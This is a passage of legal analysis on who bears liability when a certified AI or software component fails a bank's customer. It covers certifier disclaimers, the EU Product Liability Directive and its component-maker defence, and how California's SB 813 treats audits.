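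Even if the certifier ran its tests badly, the bank might recover nothing from it, because the certifier's contract is usually with the vendor. SecureIQLab's terms, for example, provide its test reports "as is", disclaim liability for losses and make the reader responsible for assessing the reports' accuracy. Courts don't always enforce such terms, but a bank that wants someone to accept liability for a wrong result should negotiate that before it buys.

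The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, damage to property or the destruction of private data can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who lost a payment would need another legal basis, such as banking law or the contract with the bank.

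Where the directive does apply, a component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions. A vendor whose conditions clearly excluded the host would have a good chance of succeeding with this defence. The defence would be harder to make if the conditions were buried in an annex, because courts also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product.

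An earlier version of California's SB 813, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that the developer of a certified AI model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law instead treats an audit that follows a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that an audit may count in a company's favour. In the Spanish case, an audit could also count against the bank, because the customer's lawyer could use the certificate's conditions to show that the bank had been told which languages the tests left out.
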